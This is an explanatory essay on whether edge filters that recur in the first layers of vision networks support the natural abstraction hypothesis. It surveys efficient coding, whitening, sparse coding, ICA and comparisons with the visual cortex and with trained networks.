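# Do shared edge filters in vision networks support claims about natural abstractions?

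## What shared filters are said to show

Vision networks, which are programs that learn to interpret images from examples, almost always develop much the same first stage of processing, even when their designs and training tasks differ. This stage consists of small filters that respond to edges at various angles or to patches of colour. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the far broader claim that the world has compact high-level summaries and that many different minds will learn roughly the same ones, including human concepts such as *tree* and *dog*. Some people who work on AI safety take the recurring edge filters as an early sign that the hypothesis is true. Sceptics reply that almost any system trained on photographs would develop edge filters, for reasons that have much more to do with photographs than with concepts.

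### What the first layer learns

A vision network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. It turns these numbers into an answer, such as "border collie", through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it. The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them little by little to improve the answers. Engineers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but not what each unit responds to.

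A first-layer unit in a convolutional network, the design behind most of the evidence in this debate, receives only a small patch of the image. In AlexNet, a network from 2012 that set off the modern boom in image recognition, the patch is 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each unit has 363 weights. That pattern of weights is the unit's filter. The network slides the filter across the image and at each stop computes

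r = Σ w(x, y, c) · I(x, y, c) + b

where I(x, y, c) is the strength of colour c in column x and row y of the patch, w(x, y, c) is the weight for that value, b is a constant, and the sum runs over every pixel and colour in the patch. If r comes out negative, the network replaces it with zero.

A filter responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left if its weights are positive in the left half of the patch and equally negative in the right half, with b at zero. A patch of plain sky gives no response because the two halves cancel. A patch with a bright wall on the left and a dark doorway on the right gives a large response, and its mirror image gives none.

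Training tends to produce filters of this sort, though smoother. Many look like a wave that fades out from its centre, a shape that engineers call a Gabor filter after the physicist Dennis Gabor. The formula is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the filter's centre. The angle θ rotates the pattern, with θ = 0 giving vertical stripes, and x′ and y′ are the distances across and along the stripes. The cosine makes the stripes. Its wavelength λ is the width in pixels of one light-dark cycle, and its phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. At φ = 0 a light stripe sits in the middle, and the filter responds best to a bar. At φ = 90° the middle falls on a border between light and dark, and the filter responds best to an edge. The exponential is a bell-shaped envelope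 of width σ that fades the stripes out, and γ sets how far it stretches along them (a γ below 1 makes it longer). When σ is small compared with λ, little more than one light and one dark stripe remain, so the result is close to the wall-and-doorway filter.

Eight numbers roughly describe an edge filter, with five for its shape, two for its centre and one for its strength. The filter has 121 weights per colour, which training could in principle have set to almost anything, so this regularity needs an explanation. Separately trained networks share the same family of shapes, but each learns a different sample of orientations, wavelengths and positions from it, along with some colour filters.

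Brains contain similar edge detectors. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's primary visual cortex, which they named simple cells, that respond to a bar or edge at one orientation and one place in the visual field. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of the hypothesis, quotes an overview by Jan Kirchner that lists orientation-selective cells in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. Kirchner cautions that the details vary, since orientation pinwheels, in which cells with different preferred angles fan out around a point, exist in the cortex of some animals but not others.

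The agreement covers separately trained networks and, at least loosely, distantly related animals, so people understandably want to draw broader conclusions from it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, discards most of the information about a thing and keeps the part that matters elsewhere. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the machine takes little more than the gear's angle of rotation. An astronomer computing a planet's orbit can treat the star as a point with a mass. In a summary for the Topos Institute, Wentworth claims that this is true of most human concepts, and that minds built in very different ways will end up with nearly the same set.

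McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that the information about a physical system that is relevant far away from it is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds should come to use the same summaries.

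Each part could be true without the others. The world might compress well in many equally good ways, so that different minds settle on different summaries. Or most minds might converge on summaries that humans don't use. Wentworth's wording also varies in strength. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the forum that hosts much of this discussion, quotes a version in which the summaries are "exactly" the high-level objects and concepts that humans typically use, a much stronger claim than "most human concepts". McDougall also reports John Maxwell's distinction between a unique abstraction hypothesis, in which humans and AIs converge on one definitive set of abstractions, and a useful abstraction hypothesis, in which different minds choose from a limited set. If two cultures divide the same sea differently for navigation, that is a problem only for the unique version.

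Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the convergence claim further, and two of the parts matter for filters. The first is discreteness. A mind could track a gear's speed of rotation, its temperature, or any of infinitely many weighted mixtures of the two. For abstractions to be natural, most minds must settle on a roughly discrete set, such as speed and temperature, and ignore the mixtures. The second is learnability. A general-purpose mind may lack some natural abstractions, but it can learn them when it encounters the things they describe. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but forms one after a few examples.

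Edge filters do not fit the first of these well. Their orientation and wavelength vary smoothly, and networks sample the range differently, so individual filters look more like the mixtures than like speed and temperature. If anything in the first layer is a natural abstraction, it is the whole family of filters, or perhaps the concept of an edge.

### Why alignment plans need shared concepts

The most optimistic use of the hypothesis is called alignment by default. In McDougall's description, a model trained on unlabelled data forms a simple internal representation of human values while learning to predict the human world. A second model, which has access to the first, is then trained on examples of what people want and learns to use that representation. McDougall is sceptical, and reports that Wentworth gives the process only a 10–20% chance of working even if the representation exists.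 It could fail because a model that can represent human values can probably also represent what humans *say* about their values, and if the training signal comes from human feedback, what humans say will fit it better.

There is some confusion in this literature about what should be natural. McDougall attributes to Wentworth a confidence of about 70% that predictive systems will end up with a simple embedding of human values. A commenter who appears to be Wentworth corrected this beneath the post, saying that the 70% covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. The commenter's confidence in this had since risen to at least 85%, but they were more uncertain about whether values themselves are natural abstractions.

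More modest plans also depend on shared concepts. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain that it becomes much more promising if an AI has simple internal representations of many human concepts, even if *human values* is not among them. If AI systems do not share human concepts by default, researchers may have to work to make them do so. McDougall worries that pushing models to share human concepts could produce ones that only look interpretable on whatever measure the trainers use.

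All of this concerns things like people, harm, honesty and promises. An AI that shared only edge filters with humans would not help any of these plans, so the filters matter to alignment only if they are evidence that AIs also share higher-level concepts like these.

### From the first layer upwards

The best-known broader claim drawn from filters comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about reverse-engineering vision networks. It uses "feature" for a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to, and "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them. The last of its three claims is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

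The essay's argument for universality starts from a claim it says everyone accepts, that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images will learn Gabor filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, the essay suggests, it would not be surprising for the same ones to form there in different networks. And if several layers of two networks contain matching features, it would be natural for those features to connect in the same ways.

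This is an argument from continuity, posed as two rhetorical questions. It has force only if whatever makes the first layers similar also operates in later layers. Olah and colleagues do not say what makes the first layers similar. One obvious difference is that the first layer receives raw pixels in every network compared, while later layers receive the output of earlier layers.

Olah and colleagues are frank about how little evidence they have. They call all three of their claims speculative and compare them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, of which two survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong. They know of earlier work in which separate networks developed highly correlated units, but they don't rely on it, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be importantly different features. They think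 a proper demonstration would characterise several features in detail, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them.

Olah and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal. A couple of low-level features, which respond to curves and to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet, two versions of Inception and residual networks. The same features appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by scene, and on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly objects and animals. From this they suspect that universality is probably true, but they say further work must settle whether the agreement on low-level features is "the exception or the rule". In the most hopeful outcome, researchers could one day draw up something like a periodic table of visual features.

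The claim was sometimes made without its caveats. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares networks to animals with similar anatomies and says that the same features and circuits form across data sets and architectures. He describes them as fundamental building blocks of understanding images.

Universality, as Olah and colleagues define it, is a claim about artificial networks. The link to Wentworth's hypothesis comes from other people. One reader commented beneath McDougall's post that interpretability researchers discuss very closely related ideas as universality or convergent learning, and pointed to the universality section of *Zoom In*. Chan, Lang and Jenner go further and use the name Universality Hypothesis for the first half of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions.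 They also present Kirchner's overview, which covers fruit flies and macaques, as the kind of evidence neuroscience can supply about how natural abstractions are across species. This groups cells that respond to oriented bars, however cautiously, with abstractions like *tree*.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's case for the hypothesis does not depend on filters. They mention that people often learn a concept from one or two examples, which suggests that humans at least share their abstractions. They also mention that machine-learning models represent some human concepts, such as trees in image generators and chess concepts in DeepMind's AlphaZero. This evidence is directly about concepts, so it can be assessed without reference to the first layer.

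### A mixed record

Chan, Lang and Jenner surveyed the machine learning evidence on universality as of early 2023 and judged it mixed. In favour of universality, different convolutional networks often have similar circuits and highly correlated units, and they learn to classify examples in a similar order. Researchers can often align the internal representations of one network with those of another. Language models of different sizes consistently develop components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time.

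However, the paper by Li and colleagues that introduced the term convergent learning also found several features that appeared in only one network. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks. The result hardest to reconcile with a strong form of universality comes from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), who trained small networks on group composition, a mathematical task with unambiguous answers. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the training data were the same.

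Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem, as of their review, showing that any form of training or selection leads to shared abstractions. They also point out that Wentworth's mathematics concerns information and doesn't address how a mind encodes it. Two systems can hold the same information in forms that are practically impossible to translate between, such as a message and its encrypted version. Olah and colleagues claim that features and weights match across networks. This is more concrete than anything Wentworth's theorems could establish, and confirming one claim would not automatically confirm the other.

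### The objection

Two kitchen scales will give the same weight for a parcel because the question is narrow and has one good answer. Nobody takes their matching readings as a sign that they would also agree about what is inside.

The sceptic attributes shared first-layer filters to the statistics of photographs. Photographs have strong regularities at the level of pixels, the most basic being that neighbouring pixels are usually alike, and edge-like filters are roughly the solution to the problem of representing small patches of them efficiently. Methods like sparse coding and independent component analysis produce such filters from image patches, with no labels and no notion of an object. If so, networks of many designs learn edge filters because they were all trained on photographs, and they would have done so whether or not minds converge on *dog*. No one has a comparable derivation of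 the best dog detector, and a network's high-level features plausibly depend much more on its training images, task and design.

Selection adds to the problem, because people notice and report features that look alike across networks, and edges are the easiest to recognise. Olah and colleagues themselves describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is hard to know what would count as a match for that unit in another network, so a catalogue of shared features will tend to leave such units out.

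Defenders can reply that the hypothesis is about capable minds with broad experience. A network trained only on ImageNet is neither capable nor broadly experienced, so disagreement among such networks over high-level features proves little. That seems right, but if these networks are too limited for their disagreements to count against the hypothesis, it is hard to see why their agreement about edges should count for much in its favour.

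One can also accept that convergence is real without concluding that the abstractions are natural. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws an analogy with convergent evolution, which gave sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs similar bodies from very different ancestors. On this view, different minds arrive at the same abstraction when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. Their agreement may be robust in practice yet "contingent and fragile" if the architecture or training changes. Shared filters are what one would expect on this weaker view, since nearly all the networks learned from photographs that people took.

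### The inference, step by step

The argument below, from filters to concepts, combines contributions from each of the writers above. None of them makes the whole argument, and Olah and colleagues would probably reject parts of it.

1. Vision networks with different designs, tasks and training sets learn the same family of filters in their first layers. Both sides accept this.
2. The agreement reflects a general tendency of separate learners to find the same structure in the world. The pixel statistics of photographs, together with a need to represent them economically, would not be enough to produce it. This is the step the sceptic attacks first.
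3. The same tendency operates beyond the first layer, so that different networks also share later features, including some that pixel statistics do not predict.
4. The shared later features include high-level abstractions, meaning representations of objects, kinds and concepts, and not only more elaborate patterns of light.
5. These abstractions are the ones humans use, and a wide range of minds would learn them, including minds that did not learn from human photographs.
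6. Therefore the natural abstraction hypothesis is true of the objects and concepts on which the alignment plans depend.

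## Deriving edge filters from image statistics

The inference from filters to concepts fails at its second step if photographs and a need to encode them efficiently are enough to produce edge filters. Neuroscientists built most of the case that they are enough between the 1950s and the 1990s, while trying to explain why brains have edge detectors. They argued that correlations between pairs of pixels explain why differences in brightness matter so much, and that subtler regularities explain why the filters are small and oriented.

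### Redundancy in photographs

Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist, proposed in 1961 that the early stages of a sensory system remove redundancy from their input. This is the core of efficient coding, the theory that sensory systems represent their usual input with as little redundancy as possible. According to a review of the theory, *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001), each unit in a group should use its full range of responses, and no two units should encode the same information. In the ideal code, the units' responses are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

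Which code is efficient depends on the input. If every combination of pixels were equally likely, there would be no redundancy to remove, but in photographs some combinations are far more likely than others. Simoncelli and Olshausen cite a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. Recording one of 16 levels takes four bits, but Kersten estimated from the share of correct guesses that a pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information.

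Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, described this redundancy in six photographs taken in England and Greece, chosen to contain no buildings or roads. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Waves with few cycles across the picture carry gradual changes, such as the brightening of a sky, and waves with many cycles carry fine detail. In all six photographs, the waves' amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the number of cycles, so a wave with twice as many cycles had about half the amplitude. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore fell roughly as 1/f². Later studies, which Simoncelli and Olshausen review, also mostly found an exponent near 2 for power.

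A 1/f spectrum means that gradual changes dominate, so neighbouring pixels are usually alike. It also means that photographs have about the same total energy in every octave (a doubling of frequency). Field pointed out that we would expect this if scene statistics did not depend on viewing distance.

Field then asked which code captures the most of a picture with the fewest active units. He compared codes made of Gabor filters of different bandwidths, each with about as many units as the picture had pixels. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies a filter responds to, measured in octaves. The narrower a filter's bandwidth, the more stripes it has. For each code he measured how much of the picture's variance came from the most active 1%, 5% or 20% of units.

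Tests on two artificial pictures showed that the best filter bandwidth depends on the input. For a scatter of random dots, the best code used the filters with the broadest bandwidth, which come closest to single pixels. For a sum of ten gratings, it used the narrowest, which come closest to pure waves. The best bandwidths for the photographs fell in between, at 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, which is roughly the range of simple cells in the visual cortex.

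Field explained that such a code moves redundancy from the relations between pixels into the responses of single units, rather than reducing it. These responses become predictable in that most of them are close to zero at any moment. A later stage can then save effort by processing only the few active units. Field also warned that six pictures could not prove anything. He searched only among Gabor filters and a close variant, which is a more serious limitation for this report. He showed that Gabor filters of a certain bandwidth suit photographs better than other Gabor filters, but he assumed the wave-like shape itself.

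### Whitening two pixels

To get the shape out of the data, it helps to start with the simplest regularity, the likeness of neighbours, and the smallest possible image. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, measured from the average, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.9. Now replace them with their sum and their difference, scaled to preserve total variance:

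s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The variance of s is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9, and the variance of d is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1. The variables s and d are uncorrelated because their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. This change of axes is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions along which data vary.

Almost all the variance is in the sum, so a code that gives every component an equal share of its capacity must reduce the sum and amplify the difference. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives a gain of 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 for the sum and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16 for the difference. This operation, called whitening, produces uncorrelated outputs with variance 1.

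If both pixels have brightness 1, the sum is 1.41 and the whitened response is about 1.03. If one pixel is at 1 and the other at −1, the difference is 1.41 and the whitened response is about 4.47. Both patches differ from the average by the same amount, but the one with a step produces a response more than four times as strong. The difference filter is a two-pixel version of the wall-and-doorway filter, so it is a very crude edge detector.

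Larger patches work the same way. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, the principal components are waves, and whitening divides each wave by its typical amplitude. Since that amplitude falls with frequency f as 1/f, whitening multiplies each wave by f, which boosts fine detail. It also boosts noise, which is a large part of the signal at the finest scales. Simoncelli and Olshausen report that Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich combined whitening with a noise-suppressing filter and got a good match to measurements of early vision.

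The same kind of calculation yields colour contrasts. Ruderman and colleagues converted photographs of foliage into the responses of the eye's long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S) and computed the principal components. These lay along L + M + S, L + M − 2S and L − M, which are roughly light against dark, yellow against blue, and red against green. So the colour-contrast filters that recur alongside edge filters in the first layers of vision networks also have a plausible origin in pairwise correlations in image data.

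### The choice that whitening leaves open

Whitening does not predict edge filters. In the two-pixel example, rotating the whitened sum and difference by 45 degrees gives the outputs 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ and 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁. These also have variance 1 and no correlation, so they are just as white, but each is a sharpened version of one pixel.

In general, let C be the covariance matrix of the pixels, which lists how each pair varies together, and let W be the matrix whose rows are the filters. The filters whiten the input when WᵀW = C⁻¹. If R is any rotation, so that RᵀR = I, then (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so the rotated filters also whiten the input. A rotation of n outputs has n(n − 1)/2 independent angles. For a patch of 12 by 12 pixels, n = 144, and whitening leaves 10,296 angles undetermined.

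Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared two standard ways to whiten image patches. Whitening along the principal components gives oriented waves that fill the whole patch. Whitening with a symmetric matrix, which they call ZCA, gives a filter for each pixel that subtracts its immediate surroundings and has no orientation. Neither method gives edge filters, which are both localized and oriented.

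In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes, a few of which look like oriented blobs. As a control, they did the same with images that had the same 1/f amplitudes but randomised phases, meaning that each wave in the image was shifted sideways by a random amount. These images look like clouds and contain no edges, yet their components looked identical, so the orientation in the components has nothing to do with edges in the scenes.

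An edge consists of many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Correlations between pairs of pixels capture how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Only higher-order statistics, such as relations among three or more pixels, capture that alignment. Simoncelli and Olshausen illustrate this with a random image that has the 1/f spectrum of a photograph but no visible lines or contours, and a real photograph that still has plenty after whitening.

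Higher-order statistics can determine the rotation, as a small example shows. Suppose two independent causes contribute to a whitened image. Each is absent from 90% of patches and has strength +3.16 or −3.16 in the other 10%, which gives it a variance of 1. An output that tracks one cause is zero in 90% of patches, while an output rotated 30 degrees away responds to both causes and is zero in only 81%. Variances and correlations are the same in both cases, but kurtosis differs. Kurtosis is a measure based on fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and large for distributions that are mostly near zero with occasional extreme values. It is 7 for the output that tracks one cause and about 4.4 for the mixed one. One can therefore find the causes by rotating the axes to maximize the outputs' kurtosis. This would not work if the causes were Gaussian, because every rotation would then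 look the same.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field built this preference for peaked outputs into a learning algorithm. In sparse coding, a set of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, called basis functions, rebuilds each image patch as a weighted sum. The algorithm looks for patterns and weights that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, aᵢ is the weight on pattern i for this patch, and σ is a scaling constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how much it counts. One choice for S was log(1 + x²), which grows quickly at first and then levels off. With σ = 1, a patch that uses a single pattern at strength 3 has a penalty of 2.30. A patch that uses two patterns at strength 2.12 has the same total energy but a penalty of 3.41. Low cost therefore goes with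 explanations in which a few patterns do most of the work.

For each patch, the algorithm finds the best weights for the current patterns, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The formula has no terms for edges, orientation or position.

Olshausen and Field used ten images, each 512 by 512 pixels, of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They whitened the images, removed the highest frequencies, and trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The functions started out random and became stable after about 400,000 patch presentations. Nearly all of them became oriented and confined to a small part of the patch, except for a few that covered low frequencies. Together they covered a range of positions, angles and scales.

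The learned filters had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. Their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the cells. The outputs also became more peaked, with a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for the random starting patterns. Their entropy, which measures how many bits it takes to record them, fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

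Olshausen and Field checked whether their algorithm would produce edge-like patterns from any input by testing it on three artificial data sets, made from sparse single pixels, sparse gratings and sparse Gabor patterns. In each case, it recovered the patterns used to make the data. Two other penalty functions gave qualitatively similar results. The edge-like shapes must therefore come from the photographs, given that the method prefers sparse explanations. That preference is an assumption, and the strength of the derivation depends on the reasons for thinking that a learner has something like it.

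### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski reached a similar result from Barlow's idea of independence. In their model every patch x is a sum of basis functions with independent strengths, which in matrix form is x = As. The strengths s are the sources and A holds the basis functions as columns. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a matrix of filters W whose outputs u = Wx recover the sources. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function g, which squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, and adjusts W to make the squashed outputs as varied as possible. This amounts to maximising

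L(W) = log |det W| + average of Σᵢ log g′(uᵢ)

where g′ is the slope of g. The determinant in the first term shrinks to zero if two filters become copies of each other, so this term keeps them distinct. The second term is highest when outputs are close to zero.

The two methods are more similar than they look. On whitened data W is nearly a rotation, so its determinant hardly changes, which leaves mainly the second term to optimise. With the function Bell and Sejnowski used, −log g′(u) is almost exactly |u| for large outputs, and |u| is one of the three penalties that Olshausen and Field tried. So with whitened input, this kind of ICA is sparse coding with as many patterns as pixels and no reconstruction error. Bell and Sejnowski suggested that the methods give similar results because both find about the sparsest outputs possible.

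Bell and Sejnowski learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four grey-scale scenes of trees and leaves. Most filters were local and oriented, a few others had a checkerboard pattern, and one measured average brightness. The mean kurtosis of the learned filters' outputs was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for the symmetric whitening filters, even though all three sets remove pairwise correlations equally well. They repeated the training from several random starting points and on images they had not whitened first. Learning was much slower, but the results were qualitatively the same.

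Nearly all of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were very fine, whereas the patterns of Olshausen and Field covered several scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on the images that Olshausen and Field had prepared, they got Gabor-like patterns at several scales too. Both methods produced the same family of shapes, but the mixture of sizes depended on how the experimenters had processed the images.

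### When separate learners must agree

Two groups finding similar filters is some evidence that photographs determine them. For ICA there is also a theorem, published by Pierre Comon in 1994. If the data really are x = As, with an invertible A and as many independent sources as pixels, and at most one source is Gaussian, then any linear filters with independent outputs recover the original sources up to order and scale. The model is therefore identifiable, which means that the data and the model's assumptions determine the hidden variables up to such trivial changes.

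The proof is short given an older result by Darmois and Skitovich, that a source contributing to two independent outputs must be Gaussian. Suppose one learner has found the true sources s and another has found outputs u that are also independent. Both are linear functions of the same pixels, so u = Ms for some invertible matrix M. If no source is Gaussian, each can contribute to only one output. There are as many outputs as sources, so each output must be a single source multiplied by a constant. The result still holds with one Gaussian source, because that source would make two outputs correlated if it contributed to both. It fails with two Gaussian sources, because a rotation can mix them into two outputs that are also independent.

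Under these conditions, agreement between learners needs no special explanation because the data determine the filters. Two programs with different starting weights, and even different learning rules, will learn the same filters if each succeeds in making its outputs independent.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis might cite Comon's theorem as support. Chan, Lang and Jenner had found no theorem showing that training leads to shared abstractions, and Comon's comes close to being one for a very simple class of learner. If the world contains independent sources, separate such learners will find the same ones.

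Photographs, however, do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Simoncelli and Olshausen explain that images are not sums of independent parts, because a near object hides what is behind it instead of adding to it. In their example, two filters that cover neighbouring places have uncorrelated responses, but when one response is strongly positive or negative, the other tends to vary more widely. No further linear filtering can remove this dependence. The components that ICA finds in photographs are therefore the best available approximation to independent sources, and a forest scene does not contain 144 hidden causes that correspond to them. Two learners can agree on edge filters even if neither has discovered anything that exists separately in the scene.

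The theorem also can't guarantee exact agreement here, because when a model fits only approximately, several sets of filters may fit almost equally well. This may partly explain why separately trained networks learn different samples of filters from the same family. If the mixing is nonlinear, guaranteeing agreement requires further assumptions even when the model fits exactly.

### How much redundancy edge filters remove

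The most damaging criticism of the derivation concerns its premise that edge filters exist because they reduce redundancy. If so, they should reduce it much more than other filters do. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured the difference in *Natural Image Coding in V1* (V1 is the primary visual cortex). They drew about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from colour photographs taken around Bristol, made grey versions of them, and tested every model on held-out data. Their baseline was a random rotation of whitened patches, whose filters look like structureless noise.

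Random whitening removed about 4.07 bits of redundancy per dimension from the colour patches, and ICA, which produces oriented filters, removed another 0.13. This extra reduction reflects orientation and every other difference between ICA filters and random whitening filters. It was 3.20% of the total reduction for colour patches and 2.39% for grey ones, and was still about 3% with larger patches.

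Eichhorn and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts unseen patches. Besides ICA, they fitted a spherically symmetric model, in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast, not its direction. The choice of filters after whitening therefore makes no difference to this model. The table gives the improvement over random whitening in bits per dimension, where larger is better.

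| Model | Colour patches | Grey patches |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| ICA | 0.164 | 0.088 |
| Spherically symmetric | 0.276 | 0.287 |

The spherical model easily outperformed ICA, although it has two adjustable parameters and ICA on the colour patches has more than 10,000. Eichhorn and colleagues also shuffled each ICA output separately across patches, which destroys any dependence between outputs. The shuffled data behaved quite differently from the real data, so the outputs had not been independent. ICA did worse than ordinary principal components at compressing images with limited precision.

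Other groups have reported larger advantages for ICA, around 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues couldn't reproduce the largest figure, even with the same colour photographs. They couldn't say why, because it was unclear which estimation procedure the earlier study had used, and they published their own code so that others could check it. They also cite work by Weiss and Freeman in which whitening alone achieved 98% of an image model's performance. Estimates of the total higher-order redundancy in photographs vary widely, and Eichhorn and colleagues consider the amount an open question.

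One reply is that bits are a poor measure of importance, because edges account for little of the information in a picture but most of what people recognise in it. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this and generated artificial patches from the ICA model and from random whitening. The ICA patches looked no more natural than the others. That counts against linear ICA as a model of images, though edge filters might still be useful as the first stage of a more elaborate model.

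A better reply is that linear ICA is too simple to show what oriented filters can do. Simple cells also adjust for the surrounding contrast by dividing their responses by the activity of their neighbours, which removes much of the dependence that linear filters leave. Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that such contrast gain control can contribute significantly to removing redundancy. But orientation still contributed little in preliminary results that Eichhorn and colleagues mention, where gain control combined with oriented filters gave an improvement of about 10% and gain control alone was only 2% worse.

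The criticism applies to only one version of the sceptic's argument. Eichhorn and colleagues got oriented, local filters from their own ICA runs, and they accept that linear ICA reliably produces them from natural images. The best rotation is an edge-like one even if it beats the others by only 3%. But the small margin undermines the idea that a need to reduce redundancy *forces* a learner towards edges. A system under that pressure alone would gain almost nothing by moving from random whitening to edge filters, and any modest pressure in another direction could outweigh the gain. The sceptic therefore needs a reason why sparse, selective outputs are useful to networks that learn to classify pictures, and a test on those networks. Simoncelli and Olshausen make a related complaint that efficient coding in general leaves out the task, because it requires a system to represent information efficiently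 without specifying which information.

### Fit and misfit with the visual cortex

Recordings from brain cells provide a separate check on the predicted filters. In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran ICA on a large set of natural images and compared the resulting filters with measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. The distributions of bandwidth, orientation tuning, length, and length-to-width ratio all matched well, even though nobody had adjusted the filters to fit the cells.

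The ICA filters did not match simple cells in preferred frequency, because simple cells come in many sizes and the filters stayed near the finest scale that the pixel grid allowed. Bell and Sejnowski had noticed the same mismatch. They attributed it partly to geometry, since covering a patch takes many small filters but only a few large ones, and partly to their algorithm's unrealistic sampling of images, since a real eye moves and the cortex keeps a map of the visual field. Filters learned from short film clips have a range of scales closer to that of the cells, and they respond to edges moving in a particular direction, as many cells do.

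In 2002, Dario Ringach found a different mismatch when he recorded from simple cells in macaques and compared their receptive fields with the filters predicted by ICA and sparse coding. The predicted filters had more stripes than the real receptive fields. Many of the real ones were broad blobs with little preference for any orientation, and neither method produced these. Sparse coding matched the variety of shapes better than ICA did.

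Both theories can be adjusted. Basic ICA can have no more filters than pixels, but the visual cortex has far more cells than the optic nerve has fibres. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field explored codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Such a code can represent a patch in many ways, and the sparseness penalty determines which one is used. Earlier models had penalised the total amount of activity. In 2007 Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of units that could be active at once, and obtained the diverse shapes, including blobs, that Ringach had described.

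When a theorist can choose the number of units, the form of the penalty and the way of preparing the images, a match in fine detail is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. Nearly all of these choices produce local, oriented filters with a few stripes, but the mixture of sizes and shapes varies with the choice. Image statistics are therefore a much better explanation of why separate systems share this family of filters than of any closer agreement. If trained networks also turned out to agree on the mixture, the simple derivation would not account for it.

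## Testing the explanation on trained networks

Sparse coding and ICA produce edge filters partly because their designers gave them a goal that rewards sparse or independent outputs. A network trained to classify photographs has no such goal. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts its weights slightly at each step to reduce its errors on the labels. If image statistics explain the first layers of these networks, they must shape the filters without a training goal that rewards efficient encoding. Researchers have looked for how this could happen by changing the images, the labels, the network design or the learning rule and checking what happens to the first layer.

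### Comparing whole layers

Two first layers are awkward to compare because they may have different numbers of filters, and the order of the filters is arbitrary. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, avoided both problems by measuring how sensitive the whole layer is to different kinds of detail. They took patches from the training images and computed their principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. A layer with K filters then has an energy profile, which is a list of numbers e₁, e₂ and so on, given by

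eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where wₖ · uᵢ is the response of filter k to a patch that consists of component i alone. So eᵢ is the typical size of the layer's response to that component. Since the components of photographic patches are close to pure waves, the profile is roughly a graph of sensitivity against fineness of detail. The similarity of two layers is the correlation coefficient between their profiles.

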